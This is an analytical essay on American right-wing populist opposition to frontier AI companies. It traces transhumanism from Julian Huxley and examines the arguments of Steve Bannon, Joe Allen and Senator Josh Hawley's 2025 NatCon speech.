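# Right-wing populist opposition to frontier AI companies and the critique of transhumanism

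## The populist right, transhumanism and the AI companies

Since about 2021, and with much more force since 2025, part of the American populist right has opposed the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The populist right is the wing of American conservatism that sets ordinary workers, families and believers against economic and cultural elites, and it counts technology billionaires among those elites. These critics accuse the companies of wanting to replace human workers with machines, and the companies' leaders of welcoming, or at least accepting, a future with little place for human beings as they now are. They call this outlook transhumanism.

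The dispute divides President Trump's allies, who include the tech right (investors, founders and officials who want fast AI development and little regulation). Almost all the evidence is from the United States, and it does not establish whether right-wing parties in Europe take the same position.

### Transhumanism from Huxley to the present

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease, limited intelligence and death. The word is older than the movement that now bears it, and it first meant something milder. Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, made it known in a short essay of 1957, the one that Senator Josh Hawley took up in a speech in 2025. The historian Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traced Huxley's use of the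 word to a private note of 11 February 1951, in which he asked himself: "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He had met a form of it in a play by T. S. Eliot. He used it in public that April, in lectures in Washington, and reached a wide readership only with the essay. (Some histories give 1927 instead, among them Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Dunér thinks the mistake comes from a book Huxley published in 1927 and revised thirty years later.)

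Huxley (1957, reprinted 2015), in *Transhumanism*, argued that human beings now steer the future of evolution on earth, whether they want to or not, and that their job is to realise human possibilities as fully as they can. He thought the "Common Man" had already learned from science that nobody need go hungry or live with chronic disease, and he expected people to demand inner fulfilment in the same way once they learned how far below their capacities they lived. He proposed mostly gentle means, such as better education, techniques of spiritual development and towns that do not depress the people in them, but he also wanted a concerted policy against population growth, to secure "quality of people, not mere quantity". The essay does not mention computers, implants or thinking machines.

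Huxley defined the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Yet a few lines later he looked forward to an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct early human. It is hard to see how man would remain man after so large a change, and the essay does not explain it. Huxley's other writings support the more radical reading. Dunér shows that he promoted eugenics (the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children), expected it to become part of the religion of the future, and imagined superhumans and perhaps even a new species. She also finds an elitist streak in him, since he believed that reason does not guide people in the mass and that they need a new faith to move them. Critics who look for contempt for ordinary people at the origin of transhumanism will find some support in Huxley, though more in his other writings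 than in the 1957 essay.

The present transhumanist movement grew only partly out of Huxley's work. The philosopher Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, maintains that its members coined the term independently and learned of Huxley's usage only years later. Dunér sees Huxley as one influence on the movement among others. She accepts that transhumanists seldom cite him at length, but argues that he helped to spread the idea of humans directing their own evolution, which later futurists adopted.

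More's 1990 definition covers philosophies that seek "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form" through science and technology. An FAQ that transhumanists compiled in 2003 gives the more moderate aim of improving the human condition through applied reason, especially by developing technologies that end ageing and strengthen mind and body, and making them widely available. More also distinguishes transhumanists, who want to change our biological inheritance, from older humanists, who relied on education and culture to improve human nature. By that distinction, Huxley's 1957 essay, with its schools and spiritual exercises, is mostly humanist.

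The deeper disagreement with conservatives is about whether human nature deserves loyalty. More writes that transhumanists do not regard it as "having any claim on our allegiance". He describes it as one point on an evolutionary path and says that people who change themselves far enough will become "posthuman". Many conservatives believe that human nature does deserve loyalty. Rachel Bovard is an organiser of the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), a yearly meeting of nationalist and socially conservative politicians and writers. She opened the 2025 meeting by saying that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism", as the Christian magazine WORLD reported in *The right's looming war over AI*.

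### Enhancement, merger and succession

Both admirers and critics use "transhumanism" for three different ideas: that technology will enhance human beings, that humans will merge with machines, and that AI will succeed humans.

Enhancement aims to improve human beings, who remain its focus. In a 1923 essay that Bostrom treats as a landmark, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane foresaw a society that would use genetics to make people taller, healthier and cleverer and would grow babies in artificial wombs. More's description of the posthuman includes freedom from disease and ageing, far greater mental powers and finer emotions, with each individual choosing the changes. This individual choice separates his programme from the eugenics of Huxley's day, at least in theory.

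Merger joins the human body or mind to a machine. The scientist J. D. Bernal speculated about bionic implants in 1929. The most extreme form is "uploading", the transfer of a mind to something other than a brain. More explains the reasoning with a thought experiment in which synthetic parts gradually replace a person's neurons, each doing the same job as the cell it replaces. According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of, so the same mind and personality might continue in the new material. More says most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism. Someone who rejects it has to conclude that the patient could cease to exist during the procedure, leaving a machine that behaves like them.

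Succession requires no change to any human being. The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for how it could happen in 1965. Suppose a machine far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and, shortly after it, the end of "the human era". Superintelligence is now the usual term for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Good and Vinge were making predictions, and a person can agree with them while dreading the outcome. Successionism is the further view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed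 humanity.

There are reasons for grouping the three together. Bostrom treats gene technology, implants and Good's machine as parts of one history, and some of the same people have hoped for all of them. But he also notes that transhumanists disagree about whether AI will bring a sudden break. A person can want to live to 200 and still want governments to stop superintelligence, or welcome artificial successors without caring about longer lives. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the columnist Ross Douthat (2025) presented merger with "some kind of machine god" and destruction by humanity's own creation as alternatives.

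The phrase "post-human future" also blurs the distinction between enhancing humans and replacing them with AI, since it covers any future in which enhanced humans, human-machine hybrids or AI systems have replaced present-day humans. A company founder's investment in anti-ageing research is evidence that he is interested in enhancement, but not that he wants AI to replace humans.

### Two wings of one coalition

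Populists had been with Trump since his first campaign, which he ran against free-trade globalism and the people who had prospered from it. Most of the tech right came later. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had supported Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, except in 2012, when he backed Mitt Romney. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he attributed this support to an unspoken "Deal" in which founders who built companies, grew rich and gave the money away received admiration from the press and help from the government. By his account, the Deal began to fail in 2013, when younger employees at social media companies pressed for rules on hate speech and misinformation, and it ended during Biden's presidency. In July 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, saying the future of their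 business was "literally at stake" (Hetzner, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*).

AI was a large part of that stake. In an interview with Douthat that first aired on 17 January 2025 under the title *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, Andreessen explained why he had broken with the Democrats. In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, he recalled asking how anyone could control AI when it rests on mathematics, and hearing that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the Cold War and would do so again if it had to. This is only his recollection of a private conversation. The economist Paul Krugman, who is critical of the industry's political shift, partly agrees with him about its cause. In *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, he also names the Biden administration's turn towards regulation as a probable major cause, but he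 thinks the Democrats had reasons for it.

The tech right has only ever been one faction of the technology industry. The New York Review of Books judged in 2024 that Trump's supporters were still a minority among the industry's elite. *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage's guide to American AI politics, summarises the beliefs that set the faction apart: AI will bring abundance, regulation protects established firms and helps China, and one federal law should override state laws.

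Douthat's other guest that January was Steve Bannon, a veteran of Trump's 2016 campaign and the best-known voice of the populists. Douthat compared the two conversations in *Does Humanity Have a Future in the Virtual and AI Age?*, a column that The Japan Times (2025) reprinted that February. He saw a deep division beneath the surface unity. Both wings wanted to fight progressive ideas about race and gender, deport illegal immigrants and remake the federal bureaucracy, but they wanted opposite things for Silicon Valley. Andreessen saw the alliance with Trump as a chance for the industry to escape both progressive ideology and the Biden administration's plans to regulate AI. Bannon thought an unrestrained industry would bring more of the globalism that Trump had run against in 2016, and then possibly a future in which the elite hopes to become cyborgs while machine intelligence makes everyone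 else obsolete.

Douthat also tried to judge which side was winning. He thought the technologists felt more secure, because Andreessen declined to criticise other factions of the right while Bannon was eager to attack the "oligarchs" and their "technofeudalism". This is weak evidence by itself, since an investor with business before the government has reason to be polite anyway. More persuasively, Douthat observed that the populists were getting their way on several issues, but not on any that would rein in Silicon Valley, and that Trump was keen to work with the industry's leaders.

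Douthat sided with neither man on the substance. He suspected that much AI work rests on a misunderstanding of consciousness, so the wilder hopes for it may never be realized. But he told readers that Bannon's warnings, though they might sound paranoid, were close to what many very clever people in Silicon Valley confidently expected. He also thought mass unemployment was not the first danger. People were still working, but fewer and fewer were marrying, having children, making friends in person and passing on a culture, and he expected AI to deepen their sense that ordinary life had become obsolete. He did not think communities could protect themselves by shutting out technology unless they went as far as the Amish. He hoped for a synthesis that would keep the drive for invention and direct it toward more human ends.

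The division was clear by September 2025, when some two dozen technology leaders dined with Trump at the White House on the same day that Hawley spoke at NatCon, a few blocks away. According to *Excerpts on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Toscano, a campaigner for children's safety online, even urged conservatives at the conference to learn from labour unions. But the camps still had contact with each other. Dean Ball, the lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, sat on a NatCon panel with Toscano. Brad Littlejohn, a conservative critic of the industry who wrote WORLD's report, pointed out that one can condemn a company's business model or ideology without condemning the technology.

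### The AI safety movement

The AI safety movement, a third group in the dispute, belongs to neither wing. It consists of researchers, organisations and donors who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. In Gage's summary, its political arm believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading developers need binding rules now, and that both parties must take up the cause. Some of its political money comes from Anthropic and its staff, so it is not wholly independent of the industry. Much of its funding has come from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, in which threats to humanity's survival are a popular priority. Populists and safety advocates can want the same law for different reasons, but the transhumanist past of some safety thinkers makes cooperation awkward. Gage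 also distinguishes the "MAGA Populists" from the "AI Populists", who draw on unions, technology workers and Democratic donors and whose complaint is about who controls AI.

### The argument in its barest form

Without the rhetoric, the populist case against the AI companies comes to two claims and a conclusion.

1. The leading AI companies aim to replace human work.
2. They aim at a post-human future, or accept one.

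Therefore, they must be restrained.

Bannon made a version of the claim about work to The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine. He said the jobs about to vanish were the entry-level administrative and technical ones that people usually hold in their twenties, not blue-collar jobs. He called himself a Luddite in the sense that he admired what the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, had tried to do. In his version of the claim about a post-human future, as Douthat reports it, the rich merge with machines and everyone else becomes obsolete. The word transhumanism covers both prospects.

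Both claims concern what the companies want or will tolerate, not what they can bring about. A company might fail at everything it intends, or cause mass unemployment without intending it. "Aim at" and "accept" also need different evidence, because a founder who thinks a post-human future is likely and keeps building has arguably accepted it, even if he would prefer another. The conclusion also assumes, as populists usually do, that the worth of ordinary people and their work gives government the right to hold back a technology that threatens them. Someone who shares that assumption needs only one of the two claims. A trade unionist may want restraint because of jobs alone, and a Christian who expects AI to create plenty of work may want it because of what he thinks a human being is.

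## Steve Bannon and Joe Allen's campaign against the AI companies

The populist case reached a large audience mainly through *War Room*, the programme Bannon has hosted since 2019. He had previously been a naval officer, an investment banker, executive chairman of the right-wing site Breitbart News and, for the early months of Trump's first term, White House chief strategist. Billot (2025), who interviewed him for the magazine UnHerd, wrote that the show went out six days a week to hundreds of thousands of committed Trump supporters, even though Spotify and other platforms had removed it.

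Billot gives no source for that figure, and the show's influence probably depends more on who listens than on how many do. In an October 2025 interview published in Becker's *Steve Bannon*, Bannon said he wants to give activists information they can act on. According to Semafor's *‘We have to increase taxes on the wealthy’* (2024), the show could "melt phones on the Hill", meaning that its listeners could swamp congressional offices with calls.

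Joe Allen provides the programme's theory of transhumanism. According to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, he has a master's degree from Boston University, where he studied religion through cognitive science and human evolution, and has toured the world as a rigger for concerts and cage fights. By 2023 he was the show's transhumanism editor. In June 2025, when he discussed his book in *Is Transhumanism Inevitable?* (Casey and Allen, 2025), Casey introduced him as its technology correspondent. *Two Drinks With. . . Steve Bannon’s ‘Transhumanist Editor’* (Weiss, 2026) used a version of the older title and reported that he was touring the country with Humans First, a conservative protest group. Musk has been a regular target. According to Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!*, Allen and Bannon attacked him in two broadcasts within four days, and Allen compared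 him to a Trojan horse with an army of robots hiding inside.

### The argument of *Dark Aeon*

Allen set out his theory in *Dark Aeon*, a 504-page book with a foreword by Bannon. War Room Books published it in August 2023. Allen (2023) defines transhumanism very broadly, as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". He writes that the merger at present consists of billions of people using smartphones, and that in time people will wire their brains directly to AI systems.

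By Allen's broad definition, nearly everyone already takes part in transhumanism. The term usually means a view about what people ought to do with technology, which phone owners need not hold. Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming* quotes a narrower definition that Allen gave the podcaster Nicole Shanahan: a drive or quest to go beyond the human by means of science and technology. That definition concerns purpose, so it fits Musk far better than it fits a teenager with a phone. One could reconcile the two definitions by saying that the designers of the devices have the purpose and the users merely go along, but then Allen has to show what the designers want.

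Allen also treats transhumanism as a religion. The title of his book, *Dark Aeon*, refers to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements whose followers sought to escape a flawed material world through hidden knowledge. One of their divine beings, or Aeons, was Sophia, who fell from grace. A famous humanoid robot is also named Sophia, and Allen takes it as a symbol of a new "techno-religion". Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Dark Aeon* explains that he compares the wish to transcend human limits with Gnostic belief and with Lucifer's attempt to gain the status of a god. These similarities do not prove that transhumanism descends from Gnosticism, and few engineers have read the Gnostic gospels. But Allen did not invent the idea of transhumanism as a religion, since Huxley privately proposed it as the religion of the future. Present-day transhumanists dislike the idea. When the transhumanist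 organisation Humanity+ staged a debate with Allen, its announcement, *Philosophy*, described him as Bannon's "attack dog" and complained that authors and politicians dwell on gods when they should be discussing philosophy and human intelligence.

Allen thinks the COVID-19 pandemic sped up the merger by pushing more of life onto screens and accustoming people to health surveillance. His publisher's description of the book also mentions government-mandated mRNA vaccines. This is the weakest step in his argument, because people can object to a vaccine mandate for overriding consent without holding any theory of transhumanism, and a policy can leave people more dependent on their devices without being intended to.

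The book then turns to runaway AI and a "predicted race war between cyborgs and legacy humans" (people without the upgrades), according to the summary Turner reproduces in *Gnostic Technochrats Transhuman NeoFeudal Vision for Humanity w/ Joe Allen*. Allen does not think this future is inevitable. He holds that salvation is within reach if people refuse to look away, which is more a call for attention than a programme. He also does not see a single plot behind all of it. In a later conversation, *Transhumanists And The WEF w/ Joe Allen*, Turner credited him with distinguishing several schools of transhumanists that differ over economics and politics, where many listeners had assumed that all transhumanists shared the vision of the World Economic Forum.

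Allen has since applied the theory to named companies. Blaze Media's *'The Emperor vs. the Twink'* describes a talk in Nashville where he presented Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as pursuing the same goal by different means. (The second nickname mocks Altman for being gay, and Allen also called him "degenerate".) He listed Altman's investments in one company that screens embryos for traits such as height and IQ, another that hopes to let two men have a biological child together, and a third that would read brain waves by ultrasound. He also cited Altman's World ID, which identifies people by scanning their irises. For Musk, he pointed to Neuralink's brain implants and the Optimus robots, which Musk expects to outnumber humans by three or four to one within a decade or two. Allen calls the robots "algorithmic immigrants", a phrase that suits an audience already opposed to immigration.

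The list moves from enhancing humans (the embryos) to merging them with machines (the implants) to replacing them (the robots and superintelligence). Musk and Altman put money into all three, so grouping them is more reasonable here than it would be for transhumanists in general. But Musk presents the implants as a way for humans to keep up with AI, and he would have little reason to help them do so if he wanted AI to replace them. Allen answers that having to keep up is the problem, because if people must take an implant to stay relevant, those who refuse it lose their place, whether or not anybody wished them harm.

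### Four strands in Bannon's case

Bannon is less systematic than Allen. He mixes religious, political, economic and national complaints, often in the same statement, though they rest on quite different grounds.

The most conspicuous complaint is religious. In a June 2025 *War Room* broadcast quoted by Salon, he counted Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the "four horsemen of the apocalypse". He said AI would be the most radical transformation in human history and that the people bringing it about wanted eternal life, money and power. He concluded, "It must be stopped." That December, a few days after AmFest, the annual conference of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, he told the interviewer for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* that "we are summoning the demon".

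Musk said in a 2014 interview that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", warning that its makers might fail to control it. Bannon has turned the phrase against Musk and the rest of the industry. It is uncertain how literally Bannon means this language. Allen told Salon that he did not take the four horsemen literally, but he thought that when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, Bannon meant it much more literally than Allen would.

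The theological argument is that God made human beings in his image, so trying to break the limits of human life is, as Bannon told Becker, a mockery of God. Doctors also extend lives, so anyone who makes this argument has to say at what point medicine becomes mockery, and Bannon did not. On the question of motive, he told Becker that all the technology leaders talk about eternal life when you meet them in person. This is hearsay from an enemy, and at most it is evidence that they are interested in enhancement.

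The same interview contains a better argument, which doesn't rely on theology. If parents can enhance their children and do so to get them into Harvard, families who refuse on religious grounds will be at a distinct disadvantage. Competition will compel them to enhance their children without anyone ordering it, so the individual choice that transhumanists promise becomes less free as more people exercise it. The argument works against any enhancement that gives people an advantage over others, but it is weaker against a cure for a disease, which helps the patient without setting anyone else back.

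Bannon's political complaint is about who rules. He asked Blaze Media's interviewer whether the "tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal". He wants to break up the large technology companies and calls himself a neo-Brandeisian, after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who thought concentrated business power was a danger to democracy. He says the Obama administration let the companies become monopolies, and that the union of private and state power that followed resembles the Chinese Communist Party's model. He also says the companies' owners do not believe in the nation-state, only in networks they control.

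This part of the case depends only on three or four companies controlling an important technology without effective restraint, not on any forecast about superintelligence. The claim that the owners form one bloc is weaker. As Blaze Media's interviewer pointed out, several of these men are bitter public enemies, and Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel regard themselves as opponents of Big Tech. Becker raised a different objection, that the pensions of the voters Bannon speaks for depend on these companies' shares. Bannon replied that the new firms would be worth more than the old monopolies, and that much of the share price was an "AI fantasy" anyway, as bad as the dot-com bubble of the 1990s. Calling the share price a fantasy is compatible with calling AI the most important event in the history of the species. The internet, arguably a similar case, changed the world after most of its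 early shares had collapsed. But Bannon cannot assume both that AI will soon replace masses of workers and that the companies selling it will earn almost nothing from doing so.

Bannon gave Billot the same warning about entry-level office work that he gave The Harvard Salient, but this time he included blue-collar jobs. He links this to immigration, arguing that companies avoid hiring American citizens both by bringing in foreign engineers on H-1B visas, the American permit for skilled workers, and by automating junior jobs. He told Billot that his three red lines were AI, visas and China. He told Becker that Wall Street would accept an "AI jobs apocalypse" as long as no regulation got in its way. This argument appeals partly because listeners can accept it without sharing Bannon's religion or caring who owns the companies.

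He considered China a threat, and told Becker that its 2015 industrial plan targeted AI, robotics, quantum computing, chips and biotechnology, which he said together lead to enhanced humans. But he also complained that American founders use the Chinese threat to protect their monopolies. He countered that they had already lost to China once, in social media, when TikTok outcompeted them.

Blaze Media's interviewer, who co-founded a company that makes AI writing tools, divided the wider fight into material arguments about water, electricity and jobs, and spiritual arguments about superintelligence as a god or antichrist, whether chatbots are helpful or demonic, and whose values the machines should have. He thinks both involve a struggle between centralised and dispersed power. The division is the interviewer's, and Bannon's question about who controls the country belongs to both categories.

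Bannon often tells reporters that data centres are draining the aquifers. The interviewer put their use at 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day, about 0.2 per cent of national consumption, and much of that serves shopping and entertainment rather than AI. The national figure does not rule out local shortages, as he conceded, but it makes water a poor reason to oppose AI itself.

### What Bannon wants done

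By September 2026, when he appeared on stage with Senator Bernie Sanders and openly disagreed with Trump, Bannon had a fairly definite set of proposals, which NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) describes. He wanted immediate executive action while Congress worked on legislation, and a permanent regulator, possibly something like the Atomic Energy Commission, which took charge of American nuclear energy after the Second World War. He also wanted to cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies. He did not want to halt American development, and he granted that the technology had "some real upsides". He had already joined more than 60 self-described America First leaders in an open letter, which The Washington Stand described, asking the White House to require government vetting of the most powerful systems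 before release.

The regulator fits his political complaint, since it would take the decision about what to release away from a few founders. It fits his religious complaint much less well. If the quest for eternal life mocks God, licensing and testing it would not change that, and the consistent demand would be a ban. He called AI a demon in December and spoke of its upsides the next September, so he either softened his view or never meant the word to cover the whole technology. The proposals also do little about jobs, because a government laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities could properly approve a model that does the work of every junior accountant in the country.

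Bannon told NPR that the largest companies were asking Washington for rules because rules could give them a "moat", a barrier that keeps smaller competitors out, while the public took on their financial risk. The same objection applies to his own commission. Three rich companies can afford to satisfy a strict licensing agency more easily than thirty small ones can, and as a neo-Brandeisian he would prefer the thirty. An exemption for small developers might solve this, but he has not proposed one. The nuclear model has problems too. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and police nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because of that conflict. Executive action would be faster, but it requires a willing president, and Trump had said that week that a "smart president" was the only guardrail necessary.

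Bannon's China proposal answers the usual objection to slowing AI down, that China would overtake the United States. He accepts that premise and proposes to cut off China's access to American technology. He claims that "we give them everything", and if China is that dependent, an embargo would stop its progress and give Washington time to set up a regulatory commission. But China has AI companies, engineers and chip makers of its own, so an embargo would more likely slow its progress than stop it, and would give it a stronger reason to replace what it now buys. A delay could still be enough if it lasted longer than Washington needed to set up the commission, but Bannon estimated neither length of time.

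Expelling Chinese staff might defeat the purpose of the embargo. NPR cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American companies or universities in 2019. Years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions. This suggests that the United States has been keeping most of the Chinese talent it attracts, though the figure can't be used to estimate how many people Bannon's order would remove, because it includes universities and some of the researchers may have become citizens since. Unless the researchers settled elsewhere, an expulsion would send much of that talent to the country Bannon wants to hold back. To justify it, he would have to show that the secrets these employees pass on help China more than their labour would. That is possible, since one stolen design can save years of work, but he gave NPR no evidence for it. An expulsion would also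 harm research, as NPR cites a finding that Americans and Chinese have collaborated on AI more often since 2018 than the people of any other two countries.

### The apocalyptic language

Many people who share some of Bannon's worries object to how he states them. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has written extensively on automation, told Salon that many of the industry's own warnings are marketing. He said that talk of superintelligence helps the companies raise money and gain status, and that their systems still compute in a way that differs fundamentally from human thought. If he is right, Bannon helps to advertise the technology he wants to stop when he tells his audience that AI is the greatest event in history. The left-wing e-flux essay *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* places superintelligence among the "hallucinated villains" that right-wing populists use to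 mobilise people, while actual data centres consume energy, minerals and water.

There is also an objection from the right. Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* warns that conservatives who admire the holy war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels may repeat its "unholy mistakes", and notes that people already discuss air strikes on data centres. The danger is real, because people who see AI as a demon will find almost any measure against it proportionate.

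People in AI used this kind of imagery before Bannon did, however, and Musk's demon belongs to that tradition. The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box?* describes a 1977 conference session at which Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and other pioneers began the history of AI with the Greek god Hephaestus and the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. They added that several scientists in the field traced their families to the rabbi said to have made the golem of Prague.

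Douthat offers a more substantial reply, that Bannon's fears resemble what insiders themselves expect, including a "godlike superintelligence" and some kind of marriage between human and machine. Douthat thought it important that insiders held these expectations, even if they prove false. He later heard a version of Bannon's prophecy from an AI specialist, Kokotajlo, in an interview that ran under the line that losing your job "may be the best-case scenario".

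Douthat's observation directly supports Bannon's claim that the companies' leaders accept a post-human future, provided that the leaders are sincere. Acemoglu doubts that many of them are. Yet Amodei's call in September 2026 for slower development of powerful models is hard to explain as a sales pitch, though Bannon would say that it is an attempt to keep out competitors. The insiders' confidence is weaker support for Bannon's claim that such a future is actually coming, because although they know the technology well, they have money and reputations invested in it. Acemoglu has moved somewhat toward their view. He once expected human-level AI to be attainable within 60 years and now thinks it might come sooner. None of these forecasts supports Bannon's further claim that the machine is evil in itself, which rests only on his theology.

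## Josh Hawley's 2025 speech against transhumanism

Bannon and Allen made their case piecemeal over years of broadcasts. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made a version of it in a single speech at NatCon in Washington on 4 September 2025. The speech is probably the fullest statement of the critique by an American politician. Hawley sets out his premises, draws a conclusion from them and then proposes laws.

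Hawley was already one of the industry's main opponents in Congress. UnHerd (2025) reported that he chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, had introduced several bills on AI, and had said the month before that he was investigating Meta over chatbots that could hold "sensual" conversations with children. His office published the speech's central passages four days later in *ICYMI* (2025). The prepared text differs only slightly from what reporters heard him say.

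### The argument

Hawley began with the Epic of Gilgamesh. The mythical king of Uruk grows afraid of death, goes looking for a way to escape it and finds a plant that restores youth, but a serpent eats the plant and he has to go home "still mortal—but still human". The "tech barons of Silicon Valley", Hawley said, are on the same quest, and they think AI is the plant. He did not number his premises, but the speech contains five:

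1. Human dignity depends in some way on human limits, including death.
2. Transhumanism, which wants to overcome those limits, is by nature the project of an elite that despises ordinary people.
3. The leading advocates of AI are transhumanists, though only the less cautious admit it.
4. AI, as the companies are now developing it, takes work and power from the many and gives them to a few.
5. The American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man.

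He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

The first premise can mean several things. If dignity depends on frailty, a doctor who makes a patient less frail takes away some of the patient's dignity, and Hawley surely doesn't believe that. If he means only that frail people have full dignity, a transhumanist can agree and still want to cure arthritis. Near the end of the speech he offers a third version, that frailty teaches humility, shortcomings teach perseverance and suffering teaches compassion. This is partly true, although suffering makes some people bitter. But someone who lived to 150 would still fail at things, lose friends and eventually die. So the third version is a much stronger objection to abolishing every limit, which Hawley describes as living "infinitely in the cloud", than to pushing the limits back.

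Hawley supports the second premise with an argument about the word "common". He says transhumanists want to overcome common limits, common weaknesses and common lives, so they want to replace "the common", and this "means replacing common people". The argument uses "common" in two senses. A common weakness is one that everybody shares, including billionaires, while common people are people without wealth or rank. Smallpox was common in the first sense, and eradicating it did not replace common people.

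Hawley's two other arguments for the second premise are better. First, he doubts that ordinary people will be able to afford the technologies billionaires are buying for themselves. Transhumanists say they want these technologies to be widely available, but they will not be the only people setting the price. Second, he observes that farmers, assembly-line workers and builders make their living with their bodies, so a utopia "where all is silicon" has no place for them. This argument works well against uploading and robots but badly against enhancement, since a stronger back would help a builder work.

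The third premise is about private beliefs. Hawley said that "untold numbers" of the tech class believe in transhumanism, many of them quietly. Nobody can refute the claim if silence counts as agreement, so it needs evidence about named people, and the speech contains little.

The fourth premise concerns power and work. On power, Hawley said every innovation of the past twenty years has been a one-way transfer "from us to them", citing phones that addict children and platforms that record each click. That is too sweeping, because the same platforms helped Trump's movement bypass newspapers and broadcasters that opposed it. On work, he relied on a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and added that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly". Even if the technology were ready tomorrow,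 haulage companies would need years to replace their trucks.

Hawley then predicted a caste system in which genetically modified "perfect" humans rule over imperfect ones with the help of AI. It is not clear what genetic modification adds to this prediction, because people who own machines that do all the work can dominate everyone else without changing their own genes.

Not everyone at NatCon would have accepted the fifth premise, that the nation was "founded on the idea of the common man". *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025), a hostile eyewitness account of the conference in The Argument, reports that Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri rejected the view that a founding proposition defines the nation and based American identity on descent and soil. A nationalist who shares Schmitt's view could still oppose transhumanism, but would need a different argument from Hawley's, such as that it would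 alter the people themselves.

### What Huxley meant by "a few of us"

Hawley bases his charge of elitism mainly on Julian Huxley's 1957 essay. (UnHerd mistakenly named Huxley's brother Aldous, the author of *Brave New World*.) Hawley quotes Huxley as saying that the universe is becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". He takes this phrase as "the clue" that when Huxley spoke of mankind directing evolution, he meant only "the better sort".

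The essay does not support this reading. Huxley opens by saying that after a thousand million years of evolution the universe has begun to understand its past and possible future. He writes that this awareness exists in one tiny fragment of the universe, "in a few of us human beings", and then wonders whether it also exists on the planets of other stars. The phrase is a little self-satisfied, since Huxley obviously counts himself among the few, but it describes who understands evolution at present, not who should rule or benefit.

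Julian Huxley's view of the future is the opposite of the one Hawley attributes to him. Huxley writes that the species can transcend itself, not only through an individual here and there "but in its entirety, as humanity". He asks how to bring out the latent capacities of "the ordinary man and woman", and says that painting, mathematics and science can mean something real to "quite ordinary average boys and girls" if they are taught properly. He also wants knowledge of these possibilities to become common property.

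Other quotations in the speech have the same problem:

- In Hawley's telling, Huxley foresaw that people, after a thousand million years of evolving, would use their "modern control of physical nature" to rise above themselves. Hawley has joined phrases from three separate parts of the essay. In Huxley's sentence, control of nature is only a comparison: a life based on knowledge would surpass life as it has been, just as modern science surpassed superstition.
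- Hawley takes the remark that ugly or depressing towns are immoral as contempt for the working people who live in them. Huxley's complaint is about the towns, and he makes it while calling for a better social environment.
- "I believe in transhumanism" is, according to Hawley, something Huxley "liked to say". In the essay it is a sentence that Huxley hopes enough people will one day be able to say truly.

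The line about "quality of people, not mere quantity" supports Hawley's case better. Huxley does not say who would decide on his population policy or whose children it would prevent, which is worrying because he was a lifelong eugenicist. Hawley also passed over a more damaging sentence, in which Huxley calls human life as we know it from history "a wretched makeshift". But Huxley is referring there to poverty, disease, overwork and cruelty, which Hawley presumably dislikes too.

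Hawley is therefore right to call Huxley a eugenicist but wrong about what the essay says. Even if he were right about both, it would add little to his case against the companies, because the present movement grew only partly out of Huxley's work, and the views of a British biologist who died in 1975 are not evidence of what Sam Altman wants.

### Motive and effect

For about the first two-thirds of the speech, Hawley mostly describes what the technologists want. He then says that "AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its boosters may believe." If that is true, his argument doesn't depend on what the technologists want, and it no longer needs the third premise.

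The two claims support different conclusions. Hawley needs the second premise, about elitism, to show that transhumanism is hostile to the republic. He also needs the third to show that this hostility threatens anybody, since an ideology that nobody powerful holds can do little harm. But he needs only the fourth and fifth to show that government should restrain the AI companies. If AI is taking work and power from ordinary people, and a republic depends on their having both, then the republic has a reason to act. That reason doesn't depend on what the companies' leaders believe, because the same vehicles would put just as many truckers out of work.

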